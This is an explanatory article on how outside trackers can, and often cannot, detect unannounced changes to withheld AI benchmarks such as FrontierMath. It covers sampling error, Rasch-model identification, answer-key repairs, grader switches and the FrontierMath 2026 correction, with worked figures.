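# Detecting unannounced changes in withheld AI evaluations from the outside

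## What a withheld evaluation is and what outsiders see of it

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI model can do. The result is usually a single score, such as the percentage of tasks the model solved. Developers publish these scores in launch announcements, and researchers plot them over the years to estimate how fast the field is progressing. Many evaluations are public, so anyone can download the questions and answers and repeat the measurement. A withheld evaluation is one whose questions, answers or grading are wholly or mostly hidden from the public. Its custodian is the organisation that holds it and can change it. An outside tracker is anyone who follows the published scores without access to the material behind them, such as a journalist, forecaster or civil servant.

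Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test. It also lets a custodian correct a question, replace a stored answer or change the grading software without the public seeing. Such a change is unannounced if the custodian publishes nothing when it takes effect, and an outside tracker may then mistake its effect on the scores for a change in the models.

### From a question to a point on a chart

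FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is a convenient case because its custodian documents most of the procedure. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, gives its current size as 338 problems, following a large correction in June 2026. Each problem is an item, meaning one question or task in an evaluation. The base set, Tiers 1–3, has 295 items, of which 10 are public and 285 are private. The harder Tier 4 has 43 items, of which 2 are public and 41 are private. Scores on the page come from the private items unless it says otherwise.

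Each test item is given to the model through a harness, which is the software and settings used to run the model on the test. The FrontierMath harness includes a prompt, a tool for running Python code and a limit of 1,000,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models read and write). At 660,000 tokens, the harness forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. Whoever runs the test chooses these settings, and a model that tends to reason at length could score differently under other limits.

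The model submits a response to each item. For FrontierMath, the response is a small Python function that returns the answer and has 30 seconds to run. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, then decides whether the response passes, normally by comparing it with an answer key, the stored answer or test for that item. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0.

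Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models and publishes a widely quoted index of them, uses a language model to grade Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of difficult academic questions. The grading prompt forbids the grader to solve the problem itself or to argue for any answer other than the stored one. This keeps the grader's own errors out of the score, but when the stored answer is wrong, even a grader that works perfectly will mark a correct answer wrong.

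The evaluator then averages the results, which can be done in more than one way. AutomationBench-AA is a test of office workflows in which the model must complete several objectives per task without breaking certain rules. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% when each task is scored by the share of objectives completed. The model completes every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the tasks, so the same responses give two scores about 27 points apart.

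The published figure may involve a further conversion. AA-Briefcase, another of the company's tests, rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and is based on comparisons between competitors. To include this rating in its index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and freezes the result when a model is added. Raschka, who copies the index totals into a gallery of language models, points out that the rating on the company's page can change afterwards. The component scores shown today may therefore not add up to the index total.

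For a withheld test in the hands of an outside evaluator, access looks roughly like this:

| Step | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Custodian; the model's provider while the model works on it | Custodian |
| Harness | Whoever runs the test; everyone, if the code and settings are public | Whoever runs the test |
| Response | Whoever runs the test; the model's provider | The provider, by serving a different version of the model |
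| Grader | Custodian; sometimes everyone | Custodian, or the supplier of a language model that does the grading |
| Answer key | Custodian; sometimes a developer that owns the items | Custodian |
| Average | Usually everyone, as a rule in the documentation | Publisher of the score |
| Published figure | Everyone | Publisher of the score |

An outside tracker sees the last row, plus whatever documentation exists for the others. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide for readers of launch announcements, describes a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. That list is enough for a public test, because anyone can inspect the items. For a withheld test, it should also include the items and the answer key, the two inputs an outside tracker cannot check.

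### How exact a score is

A published percentage comes with sampling error, and the error is large when the test is small. Suppose that a model solves a fraction p of problems of a certain kind, and that the test contains n of them, drawn independently. Each item yields 1 or 0, with a variance of p(1−p). The variance of the average is that amount divided by n, and its square root is the standard error:

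SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

For a model with a true rate of 80% (p = 0.8), the standard error is √(0.16/41), or about 6 percentage points, on the 41 private items of Tier 4, and 2.4 points on the 285 private items of Tiers 1–3. A measured score falls within two standard errors of the true rate roughly 95% of the time, so the model could plausibly score anywhere from 68% to 92% on Tier 4 and from about 75% to 85% on Tiers 1–3.

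Comparisons between models are even less precise. If two models' scores each have a standard error of 6.2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 8.8 points. In practice, both models are tested on the same items and tend to fail the same ones, which makes the standard error of the difference smaller. Calculating how much smaller requires knowing which items each model passed, and the public seldom has these item-level results for a withheld test.

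The top models on an evaluation often have similar scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes professional evaluations, in fields such as tax and corporate finance, where as little as 3 percentage points separate the best 15 models. On a test of 41 items, 3 percentage points is little more than one item.

The formula, though, describes the uncertainty in how well the model would do on other problems of this kind. Scores should vary less when the same model is rerun on the same 41 items, because an item that the model always solves adds no variation. Suppose a model always solves 29 of them, never solves 4, and has even odds on the remaining 8. Its expected score is 33 out of 41, about 80%, and repeated runs scatter around that with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 6.2. Running every item several times and averaging reduces this scatter further, but it doesn't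 reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 41 problems.

### Why custodians keep tests secret

The main reason for withholding a test is contamination. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, which can include public tests and their answers. A model may then recall an answer that it would not have worked out. Training on close variants of a test item can have a similar effect, and a developer who trains directly on the test can raise the score almost at will. A developer can also tune its models to the style of a public test without copying any of it. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives this second worry, that laboratories will game the evaluations, as its reason for using more private tests.

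It is less clear whether secrecy also keeps a test useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation, which it defines as the point where a test can no longer distinguish the best models and their scores are near the highest level any model has reached. Its saturation index for each benchmark is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

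The study also replaced n with its square root in the textbook formula for noise, which raised the noise estimate, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. By that rule, the standard error on 41 items is 16 points. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the study counts as high or very high saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues tested the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, and rejected it after finding no statistically meaningful difference. In a joint regression, only a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had consistent effects. They conclude that designers should not rely on hidden test data alone as a long-term defence, since developers can learn what a test is like without seeing its items.

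This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The sample had 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, so even a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The study also measured whether the leading models bunch together at the top of a test, which can happen without contamination if they have all become good at the task. The finding therefore counts against the idea that hiding a test keeps it useful for distinguishing the leading models, but it has little bearing on whether hiding a test prevents memorisation. It also treats each benchmark as fixed and, as noted in the study's limitations section, does not capture revised or refreshed test sets. That assumption is hard to check for private tests, because outsiders may not know when one has been revised.

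### Who holds the test

"Private" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who would notice a change.

In the simplest arrangement, an independent evaluator writes the items, keeps them and runs the models itself. For AA-Briefcase, for example, Artificial Analysis publishes the prompts and a small example set but keeps the scored tasks private. Custody can also be split between organisations. The software company Zapier supplies the 657 private tasks of AutomationBench-AA, and Artificial Analysis runs them. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) notes that its headline score differs from the one on Zapier's leaderboard, so one family of tasks produces two public series of scores. In CritPt, a physics benchmark, only the solutions are secret, and an official server grades the answers. Here someone other than the organisation that publishes the index could change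 the answer key or the grader.

Even an independent custodian has to show the items to the provider when testing a leading commercial model. These models run on their providers' computers, and an evaluator reaches them through an interface (an API) that sends the text of every item to the provider. The evaluator keeps the question file and the answer key, but the provider could in principle store the questions as they arrive. The interface can also affect results in practice. The methodology of Artificial Analysis allows for the case where every available interface to a model blocks a certain question, which may lower the score. An evaluator can avoid exposing the items only by running the model on computers that the provider does not control, which requires a copy of the model.

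According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems. It has the statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work, which it obtained only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know of the arrangement until then.

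The companies that the benchmark compares therefore have unequal access. OpenAI can compare a solution in its files with a later version, if it receives one, but its competitors and the public cannot. The holdout reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, because a company that has the problem statements can still have its own mathematicians or models work on them.

The holdout does allow a comparison. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose solutions the company has than on the 50 holdout problems, that would be a reason for suspicion. But this check can reliably detect only large gaps. With scores around 80%, 50 holdout problems and 250 others, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap would have to reach about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. One would also have to know that the two groups of problems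 were equally hard.

The most closely held evaluations stay entirely inside a developer. The company writes the items, runs its own models, grades the responses and publishes a figure in a launch announcement or safety document. Outsiders may never have seen the items, responses or grading, and only employees could notice a change.

### The growing weight of private tests

Outside trackers can no longer treat withheld tests as a minor part of composite indices, which merge many evaluations into one number. Artificial Analysis reported that version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, which it announced on 4 September 2026, put 40% of the weight on private, held-out test sets. That was double the share in the previous main version. The 40% includes CritPt, although only its solutions are hidden. Version 4.3 followed the same month and raised the share to 45%, according to Artificial Analysis.

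Version 5 came out in late October, with 60% of the weight on private test sets or hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The weights Artificial Analysis lists are consistent with this. The four evaluations that were already private in version 4.3 still carry 45%, and the other 15 percentage points presumably belong to FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test added in version 5.

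Readers take small differences in the index seriously. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on version 5, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that it had become the highest-ranked model. CritPt makes up 10% of that index, and the version used there has 40 items. If four of those items changed from fail to pass for only one of the two models, that model's index score would rise by one point, the size of Gemini's lead.

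## Why a series of scores cannot show by itself that the test changed

A score rises when models get better at the items or when the items get easier to pass. A simple model from psychometrics, the statistics of exams and questionnaires, shows how these two effects combine and why published scores alone can't separate them.

### One equation with two unknowns

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives every test-taker an ability θ and every item a difficulty b. The chance of passing is a logistic function of the gap between them, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

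P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of passing the item is 50%. One unit of extra ability raises it to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Difficulty here includes anything that makes an item harder to pass, such as a strict grader, a wrong answer key or a tight token limit.

The formula uses only the gap between the two quantities, so adding the same constant c to both changes nothing, because (θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b. This is an identification problem, meaning that different values of the unknowns predict exactly the same data. The problem is often harmless. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) points out that the zero point hardly matters when analysts fit one model to everyone who sat an exam, but becomes crucial when they compare groups.

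A series of AI scores contains two groups of models, those tested before the date when the custodian may have changed the test and those tested after it. If we add a constant c to the ability of every later model and to the difficulty of every item in the later test, and leave the earlier models and items alone, every score in the series stays the same. If c is positive, the later models are better than they looked and the later test is harder. If c is negative, the reverse is true.

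More data of the same kind won't help. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows this formally for a related model with two groups, in which any item may work differently for each group. Two sets of parameter values that differ by such a shift predict the same results, so even data from unlimited test-takers could not distinguish them.

If a score rises from 40% to 60% on a test whose items are all equally hard, the gap between ability and difficulty has grown by 0.81 on the statistical model's scale. The later AI model may be 0.81 units better, or the test may be 0.81 units easier. The AI model may also be 2 units better and the test 1.19 units harder, in which case the scores understate the progress.

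### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose a withheld test has 60 items and the custodian runs each model once. A model released in spring scores 40%, and a different model released in autumn scores 60%.

In one possible case, all the items are sound and the custodian does not change them. The spring model passes 24 items and the autumn model passes 36 because the autumn model is better.

In the other world, 20 of the 60 items have wrong answer keys, so every response to them fails. The spring model solves 60% of the 40 sound items, so it passes 24 of the 60 and scores 40%. Over the summer, the custodian corrects the 20 keys without announcing it, and the corrected items are about as hard as the rest. The autumn model also solves 60% of sound items, but now all 60 are sound, so it passes 36 and scores 60%, which is 20 points higher than the spring model even though it is no better.

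NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The correction raised benchmark accuracy but left generalized accuracy at 60%.

The 20-point gain could also come partly from progress and partly from the correction. If only 10 items had wrong keys, the spring model passed 24 of the 50 sound items, or 48%. Then 12 points would be progress and 8 would come from the correction.

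Unlike a merely hard item, a faulty one puts a ceiling on the score, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes about tests with high error rates. No model could have scored above 67% on the uncorrected test. A tracker might notice scores bunching just below that level, but only if several models were strong enough to reach it, and the same bunching would appear if the last third of the items were sound but extremely hard.

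More detailed analysis can have the same problem. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of progress in AI agents, considered a model that would estimate both how strongly ability affected success on hard items and whether newer systems had an extra advantage on them. Because the newer systems were also more able, a larger estimate for one effect could offset a smaller estimate for the other, and the data barely constrained how much to attribute to each.

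### Jumps, rankings and error bars

A sudden jump in scores is sometimes a sign that the test changed. In 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, recorded an apparently substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that a later analysis found a change in the test's design to be the most likely cause. In 1986, the assessors had asked the 1984 questions in a different context.

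But AI models do sometimes improve abruptly. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's models, probably because of the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A changed test also doesn't have to produce a jump. If a custodian corrects two items a month, scores rise gradually, as they would if the models were steadily improving.

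A stable ranking is no better as evidence. In the example, the correction multiplies every model's expected score by 1.5, so a whole leaderboard could move up without any model changing places. The same logic applies in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* describes a "link error", an allowance for the possibility that the whole scale has moved between rounds. It applies to changes in the average but not to differences such as gender gaps, because a shift of the whole scale cancels out of them.

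*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a change in voters' standard for an acceptable answer that did not show up in the ranking of models. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can pick a winner, call a tie or declare both answers bad. The study looked only at pairs of models whose versions were fixed. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet over 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

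The same data show that a flat series of scores can also mislead. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, including votes on new models. The share barely changed because voters became harsher as the models improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The improvement was large: a model drawn from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month.

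A score's error bar accounts for chance in which questions were chosen and in how the model answered them. The formula in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) has a term for each of these, but none for a change to the test between two dates.

On a test with 285 items, the size of FrontierMath's private base set, scores of 40% and 60% each have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so a 20-point rise is almost five standard errors. That is good evidence that the rise wasn't due to luck, but it isn't evidence about whether a change in the model or in the test caused it. Adding more items would narrow the error bars but wouldn't help distinguish between those two causes.

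*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the effect of a similar omission in tests graded by language models. The usual standard errors ignore the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt. In two applications, they were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. On Chatbot Arena data, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew.

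Since 2015, PISA has treated questions left unanswered at the end of a test form as if they weren't part of the test, where earlier rounds counted them as wrong. The OECD did not recalculate the old results, but it allows for the resulting uncertainty when it tests whether a trend is significant. It can do this because it knows what changed and because successive rounds share questions. Someone following a withheld AI evaluation usually has neither advantage.

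### What would break the tie

Four kinds of information could separate the two worlds. Leaving random variation aside, they would look like this:

| Information | If the autumn model is better | If the custodian corrected the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spring model's score on the autumn version | 40% | 60% |
| Both models' scores on another, unchanged test of the same skill | Autumn model ahead | No difference |
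| Item-level results | Extra passes may fall anywhere | Extra passes fall on 20 items that nobody had passed before |
| Trustworthy record of changes | No changes | 20 answer keys replaced over the summer |

Scoring the same system before and after a suspected change gives the most direct evidence that the test changed, because a fixed model can't improve. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this principle to graders by having the current grader repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Only a change in the grader can alter those scores. To catch a change in the items or the harness, someone has to rerun the whole test on an old model. With a withheld test, only the custodian can arrange that, and it has little reason to pay for a new score on a model that few people still use. The old model may also be gone, or have changed under the same name. *Beyond the Mean*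 (2026) cites GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers dropped from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

Linking two models' scores through another test works only if that test stays fixed, measures much the same ability, and has been taken by both models. Published results often have too many gaps for this. When Ho and colleagues put 38 benchmarks on a common scale, they had to drop every model with results on three or fewer of them. If the other test is also withheld, the tracker has to trust that it hasn't changed either.

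Item-level results can expose a change that affects some items more than others, even if the text of the items stays secret. The tracker still needs an anchor, an item that definitely did not change. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show the effect of a bad anchor with an example of five items and two groups of people. If the groups are instead earlier and later AI models, three items stay the same and the other two become easier by 0.6 and 0.8 units. An analyst who wrongly uses the item that changed by 0.8 as the anchor will conclude that the later models are 0.8 units better than they are and that the three unchanged items became harder. This explanation fits the results exactly as well as the true one.

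One way around this is to choose the explanation that requires the least total change to the items. This works in the five-item example because most of the items stayed the same. If the custodian had switched to a more lenient grader that made every item easier by the same amount, the method would detect no change and attribute the whole gain to the models.

Item-level results are missing mostly because evaluators don't keep them. Every benchmark run produces them, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says that evaluators routinely discard them after computing the average. Even *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how scores drift across successive releases of open-source chat models, did not keep the item-level decisions behind its published numbers.

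Outsiders lack a trustworthy record of the change. A dated note that the custodian replaced 20 answer keys would answer most of the question, but an unannounced change has no such note at the time. The custodian may not know of the change either, since the supplier of a grading model can update it without notice. If a changelog lists no change, an outsider can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody wrote it down.

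### Detection, size and cause

Detecting a change takes less information than measuring it. If the spring model scored 40% in May and 60% in November, and repeated runs normally differ by 3 or 4 points, something other than chance moved the score. Provided the model really is fixed, the test changed. The threshold for declaring a change has to allow for repeated checks, though. Li found that a common monitoring method, which reruns a standard significance test every time a new result arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

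A change to a test usually affects some models' scores more than others. If a third of the items are faulty and every model fails them, correcting them raises a model that solves 30% of sound items from 20% to 30%, but raises one that solves 90% of them from 60% to 90%. To adjust a whole series, a tracker would need scores on both versions from several unchanged systems of different strengths.

The average shift in scores can miss other changes in how a judge grades. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had two versions of the language model Mistral Small grade the same 300 research proposals. The newer version was more lenient by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. It also gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Subtracting the average shift would have made the two sets of scores look comparable, but the newer set would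 still have been almost useless for telling proposals apart.

Finding the cause generally means changing one component at a time, for example by grading stored answers with the old grader and the new answer keys. Only the custodian can do this with a withheld test. Chen and colleagues came unusually close to finding the cause from the outside because they had 1,260,967 individual votes, with identifiers that let them follow each voter over time. They found that the rise in harsh verdicts held up across prompts, models and interface versions, and within individual voters. They still could not tell whether those voters had raised their standards or were reading more closely and noticing more flaws.

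A changelog can give the cause of a score shift without its size, the reverse of the usual case, if the custodian corrects the items but never scores an old model on the new version. Even full access may not fully explain a shift. NAEP's officials had every question and every response from 1986, and they tested students again in 1988 to check the result. The report that followed named the changed context as the probable cause but called the 1986 results "not fully understood", and the officials left them out of the published trend.

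## How changes to items, graders and run settings move scores

How far a change to a test moves a model's score depends on which component changed and how good the model is. Short formulas give the size of the effect for faulty items and imperfect graders. There is no comparable formula for run settings, such as tools and token limits, but several organisations have measured how changing these settings affects scores.

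### Repairing faulty items

Suppose that a share f of a test's items are faulty, and that a model passes a share p of the sound items and a share g of the faulty ones. Its expected score is:

score = (1 − f)p + f·g

If the custodian repairs every faulty item, and the repaired items are as hard as the rest, the score becomes p, a change of f(p − g). Deleting the faulty items has the same expected effect, because the average then covers only sound items.

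If 30% of the items are faulty and impossible to pass (f = 0.3, g = 0), repairing them raises the score of a weak model that solves 20% of the sound items by 6 points, from 14% to 20%. A strong model that solves 90% of the sound items gains 27 points, from 63% to 90%. An outside tracker would see the best models gain much more than the rest and might attribute the difference to a breakthrough.

Before the repair, the highest possible score on this test is 70%, and progress below that ceiling looks slower than it is. A model that improves from 80% to 95% on the sound items gains only 10.5 points overall, so scores approaching 70% could be mistaken for a plateau in the technology. After the repair, the same progress produces a trend 43% steeper (1/0.7 = 1.43).

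Some faults have the opposite effect because they cause graders to accept wrong answers. For example, a coding task may have tests so loose that a broken program passes. If every response to the faulty items passes (g = 1), the weak model scores 44% and the strong one 93%. Repairing the items lowers the weak model's score by 24 points and the strong one's by 3.

A model can also pass an item that nobody could legitimately solve. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Omni-MATH, a public collection of olympiad-level problems. The task is to find the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular 2023 contest. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the stored answer, 22, without being given the contest papers, which suggests that the contest material had leaked into its training data.

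Two equally able models can have different values of g. If a problem's reference answer is missing a minus sign, a model that solves the problem correctly fails, and one that makes the same mistake passes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models similarly lost credit on a public FrontierMath problem after correctly answering a misstated question.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

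On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, a withheld test, that corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 items (42%). In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 items and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Even Epoch AI, the custodian, had badly underestimated f. After an earlier second review of a random sample, it estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. If models always fail faulty items, the ceiling is 95% at an error rate of 5%, 67% at a third, and 58% at 42%. The true ceiling was probably higher than 58%, since some of the corrected errors may have been minor enough for models to pass the items anyway.

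Those ceilings change what the older scores mean. On the original Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is about 50% overall. If a third of the items were impossible to pass, the model solved about 75% of the rest.

The before-and-after scores for Tier 4 come from several sources. gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5* reports that the model scored 35.4% at launch, or 17 of the 48 private items in the original version. Google's AI co-mathematician, which investigates a problem along parallel branches and requires its work to go through review cycles, solved 23 of the 48, or 48%, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

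After the correction, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a newsletter post by abvx, gave the new leaderboard scores as roughly 75.6% for the co-mathematician and about 72.5% for GPT-5.5. Seven of the 48 private items had been removed, leaving 41, and removing them alone would have raised both scores. The table is based on the assumptions that both systems had failed all 7 removed items and all 12 repaired ones, and that the 12 repaired items were private.

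| Step | GPT-5.5 | AI co-mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 17/48 = 35% | 23/48 = 48% |
| 7 failed items removed | 17/41 = 41% | 23/41 = 56% |
| All 12 repaired items passed as well | 29/41 = 71% | 35/41 = 85% |
| Reported on the corrected version | about 73% | 31/41 = 76% |

The correction can account for all of the co-mathematician's gain, which requires 8 passes on the 12 repaired items. It can't account for all of GPT-5.5's gain if that model scored 30 out of 41 (73.2%), because it would then have gained 13 passes when only 12 items were repaired. At least one pass must have come from somewhere else, such as a lucky second attempt at an item that hadn't needed repair.

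One item may also have gone unscored in some runs, leaving 40 instead of 41. No whole number of passes out of 41 gives 72.5%, but 29 out of 40 does. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies scores from Epoch AI's data file, lists two other models at 95.0% and 90.0%, which also fit 40 items better than 41. In that case, GPT-5.5 would have needed 12 new passes instead of 13.

GPT-5.5 did suspiciously well on the repaired items, passing all 12. It had passed 17 of the 29 items that Epoch AI left unchanged, or 59%. At that rate, it should have passed about 7 of the repaired items, for a total of 24 out of 41, and the chance of passing all 12 would be about 1 in 600. Evidently, either the repaired items were easier than the rest, contrary to the formula's assumption, or something besides the items changed.

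GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors, which may explain part of the excess. If the reviewers looked hardest at items where its answer disagreed with the key, the repairs would favour problems it can solve. The launch figure may also come from OpenAI's own run. Epoch AI cautions that OpenAI's FrontierMath results can differ from Epoch's because of a stronger harness, more computing time or a different subset of problems.

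Another complication is that Epoch AI could have regraded the old answers or run the models again. Regrading is enough if only the answer key or the grader was wrong, but if the question changed, the model has to answer it again. Epoch AI had used both methods in January 2026, when it fixed two Tier 4 items. For the June version, LLM Reference gives run dates of 11 June for Gemini 3 Flash and 12 June for GPT-5 Pro, a model from October 2025. These dates suggest new runs, at least for those two models.

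New runs add luck to the comparison. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the original Tier 4, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight different problems. On the corrected version, GPT-5 Pro scores 19.5% (8 of 41), up from 13% in its first runs. This gain of about 7 points is far below GPT-5.5's 37, and the formula predicts smaller gains for weaker models. But with so few problems solved, one or two lucky answers could account for a good part of GPT-5 Pro's gain.

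### How much of the rise to 97.6% was correction

The co-mathematician's 48% was a record in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41, in a run that began on 30 August. A chart joining the two scores would show a rise of 50 points in about four months.

The co-mathematician scored 28 points higher on the corrected version than on the original, and Astra scored another 22 points higher than the co-mathematician on the corrected version. By this count, the correction accounts for roughly 56% of the 50-point rise.

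Comparing the systems on the original version gives a different answer. If no system could pass the 19 faulty items in that version, Astra could have scored at most 29 out of 48, or 60%. Only about 12 points of the rise would then come from the better system, and about 37, or three quarters of the total, from the correction. Both calculations are valid, but their results differ because a repair adds more to a strong system's score than to a weak one's.

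Percentage points also understate progress near the top of the scale. On the Rasch scale from the previous section, where each unit is a fixed difference in ability relative to difficulty, the correction is 1.2 units and the step to Astra is 2.6, so the correction is about a third of the total. But the 2.6 depends on Astra having failed only once. With two failures, the step would shrink to 1.8 units.

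The comparison has other weaknesses. The co-mathematician is an elaborate system built around Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI tested it by typing the problems into Google's own interface, but ran Astra as a model in Epoch's usual set-up. This difference in harness may have widened or narrowed the 22-point difference in scores. It is also unclear whether the co-mathematician's corrected score came from regrading or from a new run.

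OpenAI, unlike Google, had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. This could have helped Astra, but it can't explain much of its score of 40 out of 41. Epoch AI had held back the other 20 problems. Even if all 7 removed problems came from those 20, Astra solved at least 12 of the remaining 13.

It is safer to say that the correction accounts for more than half of the rise in percentage points. The remaining improvement is large, but the test cannot measure its full size because scores are capped at 100%.

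### Changing the grader

A grader can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers that it accepts and b is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then a model that answers a share p of the items correctly has an expected score of:

score = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose a model answers half the items correctly. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones gives it a score of 47.5%. If the custodian switches to a grader that accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the score rises to 54%. Of the 6.5 extra points, 4 come from right answers that the old grader rejected, and 2.5 come from additional wrong answers that the new one accepts. The new score is further from the true 50%, even though the new grader is much better at recognising right answers.

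The same switch adds 5.6 points to the score of a model that answers 20% of items correctly and 7.7 points to the score of one that answers 90% correctly. It therefore raises all the scores on a leaderboard by roughly the same amount, whereas repairing impossible items favoured the strong model by 21 points. If only b had risen, the weakest models would have gained the most.

A tracker who knew a and b could work backwards from the score:

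p = (score − b)/(a − b)

The rates must be current, however. Putting the old rates into the formula with the new score of 54% gives p = 57.6%, a false gain of almost 8 points.

Ballon and colleagues measured the effect of changing the grader by having two language models judge the same answers. They began with the 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH. A mathematician edited 647 of them and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for checking against a single reference answer, for example because they asked for a proof or depended on a missing picture. Five AI models answered the remaining 4,181.

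One judge was Omni-Judge, a small open model that the Omni-MATH team had trained to grade answers. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with a grading prompt adapted from Humanity's Last Exam. Both judges graded the same answers, so luck in answering the problems cannot explain the differences between their scores.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |
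| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first. No single pair of a and b fits all five models, probably because the models write their answers in different forms and Omni-Judge handles some forms better than others. The two judges differ most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where GPT-5 mini scores Gemini 12 points higher than Omni-Judge does and Kimi 3.9 points lower. A custodian who replaced one judge with the other would therefore raise some models' scores on hard problems and lower others'.

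Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding cases where the dataset was wrong, Omni-Judge had made the mistake in 96.4% of them. It often failed to recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent. In one case, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the stored answer was 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, but its score moved by only 1.1 points because most of the disagreements cancelled out. For both figures to hold, Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are correct, Omni-Judge accepted about 95% of GPT-5's right answers and 23% of its wrong ones.

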